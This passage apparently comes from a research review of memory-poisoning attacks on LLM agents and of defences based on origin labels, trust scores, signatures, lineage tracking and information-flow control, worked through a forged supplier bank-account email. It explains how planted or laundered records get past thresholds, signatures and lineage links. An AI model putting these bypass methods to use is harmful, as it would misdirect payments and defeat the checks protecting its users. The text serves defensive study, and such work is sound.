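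Training for agent memory has mostly targeted skills other than judging source reliability. Yang and colleagues' TRUSTMEM training rewards records that are faithful to their source, whether or not the source is truthful. In Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Verifiable Memory* (2026), an agent learns when to add, revise, delete or retrieve records. A verifier scores each step on its relevance to the task, grounding in evidence, progress and accuracy in preserving information. A step that accurately copies a forged email into memory could score well on all four.

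In the most promising recent work on sources, Schuster and colleagues found that models abandon a credible source when a less credible one repeats its claim. Their fine-tuning method reduced this effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources, even for kinds of source absent from the training. This would help an agent whose memory contains three copies of one email. But the method preserves a model's existing preferences, such as favouring government agencies over social media users, and doesn't teach it which sources have proved reliable.

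### An experiment that could settle the question

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the choice between conflicting sources as an open problem and outlines a good test. The test would pair the same question with true updates, plausible false updates and insufficient evidence. Researchers would vary the source and date while keeping the possible answers the same, and count justified and unjustified changes in the model's answers. An experiment on agent memory would also need to include actions and their consequences.

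In such an experiment, an agent would be asked to pay an invoice using one record of the supplier's account number. The record would be worded the same way whatever its origin, and the system would label the origin separately. A simulator would determine whether the account was genuine, and the probability that it was not would depend on the record's origin. The agent would report the probability that the record was bad, then pay, phone the supplier at a cost of $5, or hand the invoice back. Its reward would combine a score for the reported probability with the money it spent or lost.

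With the error rates from the earlier example, the agent should act as follows. The amounts in brackets are the expected losses from paying without a call.

| Origin label | $200 invoice | $1,000 invoice | $50,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (0.1% wrong) | Pay ($0.20) | Pay ($1) | Phone ($50) |
| Email (1% wrong) | Pay ($2) | Phone ($10) | Phone ($500) |
| No label (0.28% wrong overall) | Pay ($0.56) | Pay ($2.80) | Phone ($140) |

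An agent that always phoned about emailed records would waste $3 on each $200 invoice, and one that looked only at the amount would treat the two $1,000 invoices alike. The agent needs to use both the origin and the amount to do well. The payoff for phoning also matters. When Schuster and colleagues gave models the option to answer that a conflict had no solution, most still usually chose a side.

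Researchers should train the model on many invented sources, each with a short history of right and wrong claims. They should reassign the histories at random so that the model can't use a source's name to judge its reliability. By varying the length of the histories, they could test whether the model learns how much to discount. If all levels of reliability were equally likely beforehand, the next claim from a source that had been right in 19 of 20 claims would have about a 91% chance of being right, compared with only 75% for a source that had made two claims and been right both times.

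The trained agent would then face conditions that it had not met in training:

- **New sources.** Its estimates should follow the histories of sources whose names it has never seen. If it succeeds only with familiar names, it has memorized the labels.
- **Missing labels.** Its credence should return to the average for all records, since giving unlabelled records the benefit of the doubt would encourage attackers to remove labels.
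- **Wrong labels.** Suppose the system swaps the labels of the 95% and 60% sources in a tenth of cases. Claims labelled as coming from the better source are then right 91.5% of the time and the others 63.5%, so the agent should treat the sources more alike.
- **Forged labels.** A record might state in its own text that the owner confirmed the account. The agent should not treat this as equivalent to the system's label.
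- **Adaptive attackers.** They should be able to reword records, add copies and give a source an honest history before they use it to lie.

Fixed attacks would not be enough for the last test. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues used the same optimized texts on several models. With the Letta memory system, GLM-5.3 Flash retrieved the planted content on every later task but pursued the attacker's aim on only 15% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved it on 72% and pursued the aim on 46%. The attackers had optimized the texts against Luna, so GLM's lower rate may only mean that the texts worked less well on it.

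The most important control is a second model trained the same way but with the labels shuffled, so that they carry no information. If it does as well as the first model, the improvement came from practice at paying invoices. The researchers should also test a flagship model without this training, using the same labels. In the test by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, GPT-6 Sol already followed the source with the better track record every time, so the training might add little to the best models.

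The main test would be to swap a record's source label, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the agent's estimate and action change. A successful agent would adjust both by about the right amount for new sources, and would still use good records without making needless calls.

### Objections to training

One objection is that attack data is expensive and too narrow. Attackers keep inventing new methods, and a model may learn only the patterns in its training set. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) partly support this worry in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*. They trained the same model on different sets of questions about remembered conversations and scored how closely its answers matched the correct ones. On questions about facts that had changed, the untrained model scored 0.124. It scored 0.121 after training on a benchmark without such questions, and 0.147 when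 60 examples from a second benchmark that included them were added. There were only 64 test questions of this type, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

The proposed experiment avoids much of this work because it needs attackers only for testing. For training, researchers can attach different origins to ordinary records and use the simulator to determine which are false. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that debates between models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were good enough to train one with 70 billion, so the examples don't have to come from a large model. Training on invoices alone would still be too narrow, so it should also include addresses, appointments and company policies.

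Sources' error rates are harder to determine outside a simulator. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility without human labels by measuring how much documents agree with each other, but it can fail when most of the retrieved documents are unreliable. Training on such estimates could teach an agent to trust a false claim because several documents repeat it.

A second worry is that the model will learn to rely too much on labels. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something like this when their tags were right 95% of the time instead of always. The model gave more weight to false definitions with the reliable tag than to true definitions with the unreliable one, even though answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. An agent trained to rely on the owner's label might likewise ignore a message from the bank that the account doesn't exist.

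Training can reduce this problem by including cases in which direct evidence contradicts the label and the agent gets a higher reward for following the evidence. Varying the invoice amount also prevents the agent from choosing an action by the label alone. But training makes label security more important, because if an attacker can make the system attach the owner's label to a forged record, a well-trained agent will rely on that record more than an untrained one would.

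An agent can also be too distrustful. In a pilot study by Chen and colleagues, before their training, Qwen3.5-4B rejected everything in 55% of cases where some of the retrieved text was unsafe, and used only the good parts in 30%. The larger 9-billion-parameter model rejected everything in 70%. Filters can also reject too much. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that one set-up with GPT-4o-mini rejected every candidate record, including the harmless ones. But in a second experiment, the filter accepted 54 poisoned records and gave them all perfect trust scores.

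The persuasion experiment is the best answer to this objection, since balanced training produced a model that was better at both resisting and accepting persuasion. A reward that penalizes every needless call should have a similar effect.

Rare failures are a more technical difficulty. Several of these training methods sample a group of attempts at the same task and reward each attempt according to how far it is above or below the group's average:

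*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. When He and colleagues rewarded only exact answers, nearly every attempt in their groups of four scored zero, so they had to switch to a reward that gave partial credit. The same thing happens when failures are rare. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 1 of 100 attempts, all the attempts in a group of eight will avoid it 92% of the time.

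Scoring the agent's reported probabilities helps because attempts with different estimates receive different rewards. A simulator can also compare an estimate with the true error rate instead of a single outcome, which removes most of the noise. The trainer can include far more bad records than the agent will meet in use, then correct the agent's estimates afterwards. If half of the training records are bad but only 1% are bad in practice, the correction divides the odds by 99, so an estimate of 50% becomes 1%. The correction works only if the developer knows roughly how common bad records are in practice, and firms may have few confirmed cases from which to estimate that.

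Perhaps the most serious objection to this training is that ordinary software could do the same job. *Forget to Improve* (2026) added a penalty for doubtful origin to the score that ranks an agent's records. This cut the success rate of injection attacks from over 60% to 3% without training the model to be suspicious. The system detected the attacks partly because they resembled instructions, so that part would not work on an ordinary-looking bank notice. But *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a trust score that can be capped based on a record's origin, however convincing its wording. With reliable source labels and known error rates, a few lines of code could also multiply the chance of error by the size of the invoice to decide whether to phone.

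The experiment should therefore compare the trained model with such a program. The program would probably do better on the invoices in the table, where one labelled record determines the payment. A trained model would be more useful when the agent must first work out which records an action depends on, notice that three of them came from the same email, or judge whether a new message makes an old record doubtful.

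## Origin labels and trust scores attached to records

Both a trained model and a few lines of code would need information that Northfield's new account number came from an email before they could treat it more cautiously than a number from the owner. Developers have proposed several ways to supply that information or manage without it, but each fails when an attacker can influence what the system measures.

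### Scores with a cut-off

A common approach is to give each record a trust score and ignore records that score below a threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested this on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attacks followed MINJA, which gets an agent to treat one patient's data as another's. A guard model scored each candidate record from 0 to 1, based on whether its code was safe, whether it was relevant to the question and whether the answer was correct. The system adjusted the score after further checks, including a search for known ways of swapping patients, and reduced the scores of older records.

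The researchers ran 101 poisoned queries against two models. In the GPT-4o-mini run, all 23 candidate records scored 0.4 or less and were rejected, and only two of them came from poisoned queries. In the Gemini 2.0 Flash run, 82 of 151 candidates scored exactly 1.0 and entered memory, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

The researchers' own results suggest that calibrating the threshold, as they recommend, wouldn't help. In the Gemini run, no record scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have let in the same 82 records. Only 34% of the records with a perfect score were harmless. The guard failed even though it could compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a deployed agent couldn't do. Lowering scores as records age doesn't help against a recent forgery either.

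Louck tried a judge model whose scores were more spread out and tested it on attacks that disguised where a claim came from. With a threshold that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. A stricter threshold cut this to 3.7% but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. The judge stopped every attack only when it blocked all the legitimate actions too.

The hospital study's results on existing records are more encouraging. The researchers tested 50 differently worded attack prompts on one pair of patients, first with the agent's memory empty and then with six genuine records in it, including two about the patient whose data the attacker wanted to replace. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer.

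| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | up to 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | up to 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | up to 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent searched its memory by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Genuine questions about the same patient were often closer to the new question than the planted ones, which also contained the other patient's number. When the agent retrieved more records, they again included the planted ones.

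The researchers expect the attack to be very hard in a hospital with millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because the difficulty depends on how many genuine records match the particular question. A firm might have hundreds of records about other suppliers but only a few about Northfield.

### Keeping the verifier's result

A single score also hides why the system trusted a record. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, store more of the evidence. After each task, a verifier model rates the agent's work from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it completed the task, fitted the evidence, ran properly and produced a lesson that should generalize. In the ordinary case, the reward is

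*R* = ¼ Σ E[(*vⱼ* − 1) / 4]

Here *vⱼ* is the rating on criterion *j*, and the expectation is over the probabilities the verifier assigns to each possible rating. A record becomes active only if *R* is at least 0.70 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60. In uncertain cases, the verifier checks again, focusing on evidence and risk. The system saves the reward, confidence, verdict and verification time with the record, and later uses them to rank search results, settle conflicts and decide what to archive.

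On four benchmarks of terminal, programming and web tasks, MemGuard beat the best earlier memory system tested by up to 7.9 percentage points. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it also beat a version that used the verifier once and then discarded the results. This is good evidence that saved verification results help an agent avoid repeating its own mistakes.

It is much weaker evidence about forgeries, because those benchmarks measure success at ordinary tasks. The verifier also sees only what the agent saw, such as error messages and confirmations on a web page. Suppose the agent pays Northfield's invoice into a fraudster's account and nothing returns an error. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 4 would give a reward of 0.94, well above the threshold.

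### Comparing a record with its neighbours

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to MemGuard, judges a record by comparing it with related ones. The agent works out what each retrieved record would lead it to do, which gives several lines of reasoning about the same request. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the method then measures how far each line diverges from the others and removes records whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It also stores lessons from the failures it detects in a separate memory and consults them before later actions. *A-MemGuard* reports that this cuts attack success rates by over 95% with little loss of usefulness.

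This method can catch a record that looks harmless alone but leads to an odd action in a particular situation, which a filter that reads one record at a time will miss. But it needs a majority of good records. Karamchandani and colleagues found it effective when attackers planted only a few records, but not when the researchers themselves forged a majority. A single record has nothing to be compared with, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check for it. If Northfield's old account appears in ten records and the new one in a single record, the method will reject the new account even if it is genuine.

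Sharma tested a simpler consensus check inspired by A-MemGuard. It compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the answer without memory when the two differ. With this check, 3.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.0% under Sharma's own defence. The questions were about the policies of an invented company, so the model couldn't have known the answers without memory. Sharma notes that the check therefore flagged the false record reliably. But a true record would also have changed the answer, so the check would probably reject most useful records too. Sharma compared the defences only on attack success, which doesn't measure this loss.

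*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for coordination in the metadata of retrieved records instead of disagreement in their text. Its detector checks each batch for a common writer, a burst of writes and a shared context at the time of writing. It passes clean batches, flags those that look coordinated and sends borderline ones to a judge model. In the two cases where the paper reports that the judge fails, the metadata detector caught at least 93% of attacks, while the judge alone caught none with Mistral 7B and 31% with Llama 3.1 70B. Across 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset, the median detection rate rose from 30% to 100%, with about two thirds fewer calls to the judge.

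*MemShield* also comes with a statistical guarantee, but it covers false alarms by the judge. If the judge's threshold is set on *N* harmless examples with a target false alarm rate of α, its average false alarm rate on similar data is at most

α + 1 / (*N* + 1)

The bound in the tests was about 8.2%, as a 5% target and 30 examples would give. It doesn't limit the number of attacks the system misses. The detector looks for coordination, which is absent when there is only one forged notice, and three notes saved from one genuine email might look coordinated.

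Another option is to store a claim without treating it as established. *Before It Persists* describes SAGE-Mem, which keeps observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they have enough independent support and don't conflict with anything. Northfield's notice would remain evidence because it conflicts with the old account number. That status is sensible whether the notice is genuine or forged, as long as the agent phones before making a large payment. If the agent ignored all observations that hadn't become beliefs, it would keep paying the old account after a genuine change.

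### Signatures and random samples

Sharma's defence, SMSR, first signs each record. When the agent saves a record, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, the system discards any record without a valid code. This works against attackers who can write to the database but don't have the key. It cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero, including attacks worded to get past content filters.

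An attacker doesn't need the signing key if they use the agent in the normal way, because the server signs whatever the agent saves. When signatures were the only defense, these attacks still succeeded at least 93% of the time. Northfield's forged email is an attack of this kind, since the agent would read it and save the new account number itself.

For signed records, SMSR relies on the random draws and majority vote described earlier. Its certificate is an upper bound on how often the attacker wins that vote. Suppose the search returns *m* records, of which *t* are bad, and each of *n* draws contains *k* of them. The probability that a draw contains at least one bad record is

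*p* = 1 − C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The bound is the probability that this happens in more than half of the draws:

δ = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every *i* greater than *n*/2

With 20 matching records and five draws of five records each, the bound is 10.4% for one bad record, 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three. Keeping it at or below 10% would take 21 matching records for one bad record, 39 for two and 57 for three. One email that leads to three bad records could therefore undo most of the protection.

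The certificate doesn't depend on how the planted record is worded, because it assumes that the model gives the attacker's answer every time a draw contains a bad record. The attack's 8.0% success rate in the tests with 20 matching records is within the bound for one bad record. SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% when the agent itself wrote the false record after a conversation with the attacker.

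The certificate limits only the chance of an answer that the judge model labels malicious, so an answer of "I don't know" counts as a success for the defence. The proof also seems to have a small gap, because its bound ignores ties. The software returns the most common of three verdicts (correct, malicious or neither), so two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones.

In one set of 15 scenarios, the attacker won 93.3% of the time when Sharma counted identical answers, compared with 13.3% when the judge grouped the same answers by meaning. Counting identical answers favored the attacker because the false answers all repeated one specific claim, while the honest ones varied in wording and split the vote.

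The defence needs ten model calls per question instead of one and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. The loss would be much larger for a fact that appears in a single record, because if only one of 20 records is a genuine notice, the chance that a majority of the draws would include it is only 10.4%.

### Tracing what a record was derived from

A signature identifies who wrote a record, but the agent may have written it from somebody else's text. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore saves each record's ancestry. It signs every record and links it to its parents, which are the records or tool results in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new record. The software can set every weight to 1, ask a second model to estimate the weights, or derive them from the attention of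 the model that wrote the record.

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted sources to 3 for external ones such as web pages. A new record *c* gets the worst level among the parents *p* that influenced it strongly:

level(*c*) = max of level(*p*) over all parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks whether any record used to support the action derives from an external source. If one does, the gate can refuse, ask the user, or remove the doubtful record and let the agent try again. It also has rules about which sources may supply each detail, so a trusted bill may supply the recipient of a payment but an outside to-do list may not. If a trusted source has a different value for that detail, the gate can substitute it. Northfield's invoice has no bank details, so the gate would have nothing to substitute and would refuse the payment or ask the owner.

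Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted level persists along any chain of records in which every link is above the threshold τ. But if no parent passes the threshold, the system labels the new record trusted. In one of their tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous one's weight. With τ = 0.30, the fourth link still counts, at 0.31, but the fifth, at 0.22, does not, so the record at the end of the chain becomes fully trusted although its content came from a web page.

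Developers can lower the threshold or label such records untrusted, but both produce more false alarms. Counting every parent fully does too. If the owner mentions a holiday while an unrelated email is in the context, a note about the holiday would inherit the email's low trust.

In a scripted test with no live model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. On six banking attacks in AgentDojo, it reduced successes from six to none under settings the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Under ordinary settings, only one of the six had succeeded without a defence. These results show that the mechanism works as designed when the links are right, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a model would estimate the links correctly in a busy office.

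### How an origin gets laundered

Louck studies attacks that try to break those links by laundering a record, which means removing its untrusted origin while keeping its effect on the agent. The agent may launder a record itself by summarizing an email and saving the summary as its own note. A trusted tool may return the attacker's text, as when the agent searches the owner's mailbox and finds the forged notice there. Or the attacker may send several messages that appear to confirm one another.

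Let *D*(*x*) be the level of authority that a defence gives to record *x*. The defence is malleable if some series of these steps, written *s*, raises that level without any real endorsement:

*D*(*s*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

Under Louck's main theorem, defences that judge a record by its content, or by a derivation link that can be inferred from content, are malleable and can let an untrusted record authorize an action. This can also happen if labels aren't fixed when records are written. It can't happen if the labels are fixed then and extra authority comes only from independent trusted sources or the user.

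These claims come from the computer search of a small model described earlier. In the short counterexample to content and lineage, the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it. Larger systems can take the same steps, so that result should carry over to them. Safety in a small model doesn't automatically carry over, so Louck also had the computer check that no single step could break a more general safety condition. Extending the safety result to any number of records and sessions still relies on an argument by hand.

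The first part is slightly too broad. A defence that never allows any action trivially decides from content, yet nobody can raise its level of authority. The second part does not imply that labels are the only route to safety. An agent that phoned every supplier before every payment wouldn't need labels, but labels let a system skip some of those calls.

### Fixing the origin at the write step

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, puts the label outside the model's control. Separate software, called the monitor, labels each record's origin by the channel it arrived through, never by its text. Records from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, the agent's own notes may only inform an answer, and outside content may not justify any action. A summary inherits the lowest status among its sources, and so does the output of a tool that received untrusted input.

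When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor checks whether an untrusted record supplied the recipient. If one did, Louck requires either two independent trusted sources or new permission from the user. That permission works once and only for the exact recipient and amount, so nobody can change the account after the user has agreed.

Louck tested this on eight models and compared it with stand-ins for other defences. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of legitimate actions that the agent took without asking the user.

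| Rule | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate actions with trusted support | Legitimate actions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Score the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Track data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Fix the origin when saving | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck wrote all the rules, so the table doesn't compare the actual products or research systems that inspired them. The rule for derivation links treats a record as trusted when its ancestry is unclear, as MemLineage does by default. In a smaller test on three models, Louck reversed that default. Summaries no longer got through, but 74% of attacks via a trusted tool still did, and the rule blocked every legitimate action with an unclear origin.

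The zeros for TMA-NM are also unsurprising, because the test gave the monitor correct labels. With correct labels, a rule that refuses every unsupported action based on untrusted records will stop all these attacks. A test with the memory product Mem0 was more informative, because Mem0 rewrites what it stores. The monitor kept the labels separately, so they survived the rewriting. The attack success rate fell from 50% to zero, and the agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions, as many as without the defence.

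These results assume that attackers can't forge a label, break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user gives permission. The developer also has to decide which tools count as trusted. A search of the owner's mailbox can return text written by a stranger, even if the mail software is secure and the search itself contains nothing suspicious. If the developer treats everything the mail tool returns as trusted, the forged notice will be allowed to direct a payment.

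Requiring two sources limits the damage from one bad label. In Louck's tests, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while an attacker who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Two sources that drew on the same upstream data were just as dangerous when the monitor counted them separately. No attack succeeded when the monitor had information about the connection and counted them as one source.

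The drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that every legitimate action that relies on an outside claim and lacks two trusted sources needs the user's permission. Few small firms will have two independent databases of their suppliers' bank accounts, so the owner would have to approve each payment that relied on an emailed account number. That is clearly right for a $50,000 invoice, but for a $200 invoice, as calculated earlier, even a phone call would cost more than it saved. Louck suggests asking for more sources when an action could do more harm, but treats a single source as insecure however little harm the action could do.

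### Limiting what doubtful data can trigger

Louck's monitor applies information-flow control, an older idea in computer security. Software tracks where each piece of data came from as a program uses it, and a policy determines how each kind of data may be used. Two designs from 2025 apply information-flow control to agents during a single task.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing any emails or web pages. The other reads untrusted text and extracts details such as a date or an account number, but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records the sources of each value and checks each action against a policy before taking it.

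If the owner asks the agent to pay Northfield's invoice, text in an email can't add a second payment, because the program was fixed before anybody read the email. The account number can still come from the email, so the policy has to state which sources may supply a recipient. If the number came from any other source, the software asks the owner or stops.

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, labels data for integrity (whether outsiders could have influenced it) and confidentiality (who may see it). It can keep an untrusted result in a variable that the planning model doesn't read. Otherwise, one doubtful email might influence everything the model does after reading it, and a strict system would have to restrict all those later actions.

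These designs give much firmer protection than training a model to ignore suspicious text, because the software enforces the policy even if the text misleads the model. They also make some tasks slower or impossible. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A request such as "do what Anna's email asks" is particularly difficult, because the plan has to come from the email.

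How much these defenses reduce task completion depends heavily on whether doubtful data can be approved. When Louck removed the option for trusted sources to support such data, attacks still never succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The affected tasks were legitimate and needed outside information.

Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES's labels are lost when the model writes a new record to long-term memory from labelled data and a later session retrieves it. Louck's stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES did no better than having no defence because it assumed that everything in memory was clean. That result doesn't show a weakness in how the two systems handle a single task. If the memory store saved each label with its record, the same policies could apply in later sessions.

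A false claim can also bypass policies that govern only actions if the agent repeats it to the user. Suppose the owner asks the agent which account Northfield uses, and the agent answers with the forged number. Louck's monitor allows this because answering moves no money, and it relies on the agent to mention where the number came from. If the owner overlooks the source and types the number into the next payment request, the number arrives through the user's channel with full authority, and the software has no link between it and the email.

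### A correct label on a false claim

Even a perfect record of origins can't show whether a claim is true. Somebody may have broken into Northfield's real mailbox, in which case the sender's address and any signature would be genuine. Northfield's accountant may have mistyped a digit. Or the notice may have been correct in March but outdated by June because Northfield changed banks again.

Users save false claims in good faith, too. In the earlier example, 80 account numbers came from the owner and 20 from emails. Suppose instead that the owner reads the 20 emails and tells the agent about the new accounts without phoning anybody. All 100 records now have the owner's label, and every label is accurate. But the average chance of error for records with that label has risen from 0.1% to 0.28%, the same as if there were no labels at all. The agent would pay a $1,000 invoice without a call, even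 to one of the 20 accounts that it should have checked.

Asking the owner for permission may not help. An owner who believed the email will approve the payment, and a single-use permission then guarantees only that the money goes to the account in the email. The request would be more useful if it included the facts that the account number came from an email in March and that nobody had phoned Northfield since.

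The system would have to save those details when it wrote the record. For a claim from the owner, that means storing how the owner knew, because "told by the owner, who read it in an email" calls for a different decision from "told by the owner, who phoned Northfield". The agent could ask once, when the owner mentions the new account. This takes a few seconds and would let the agent again distinguish the 20 doubtful numbers from the other 80.
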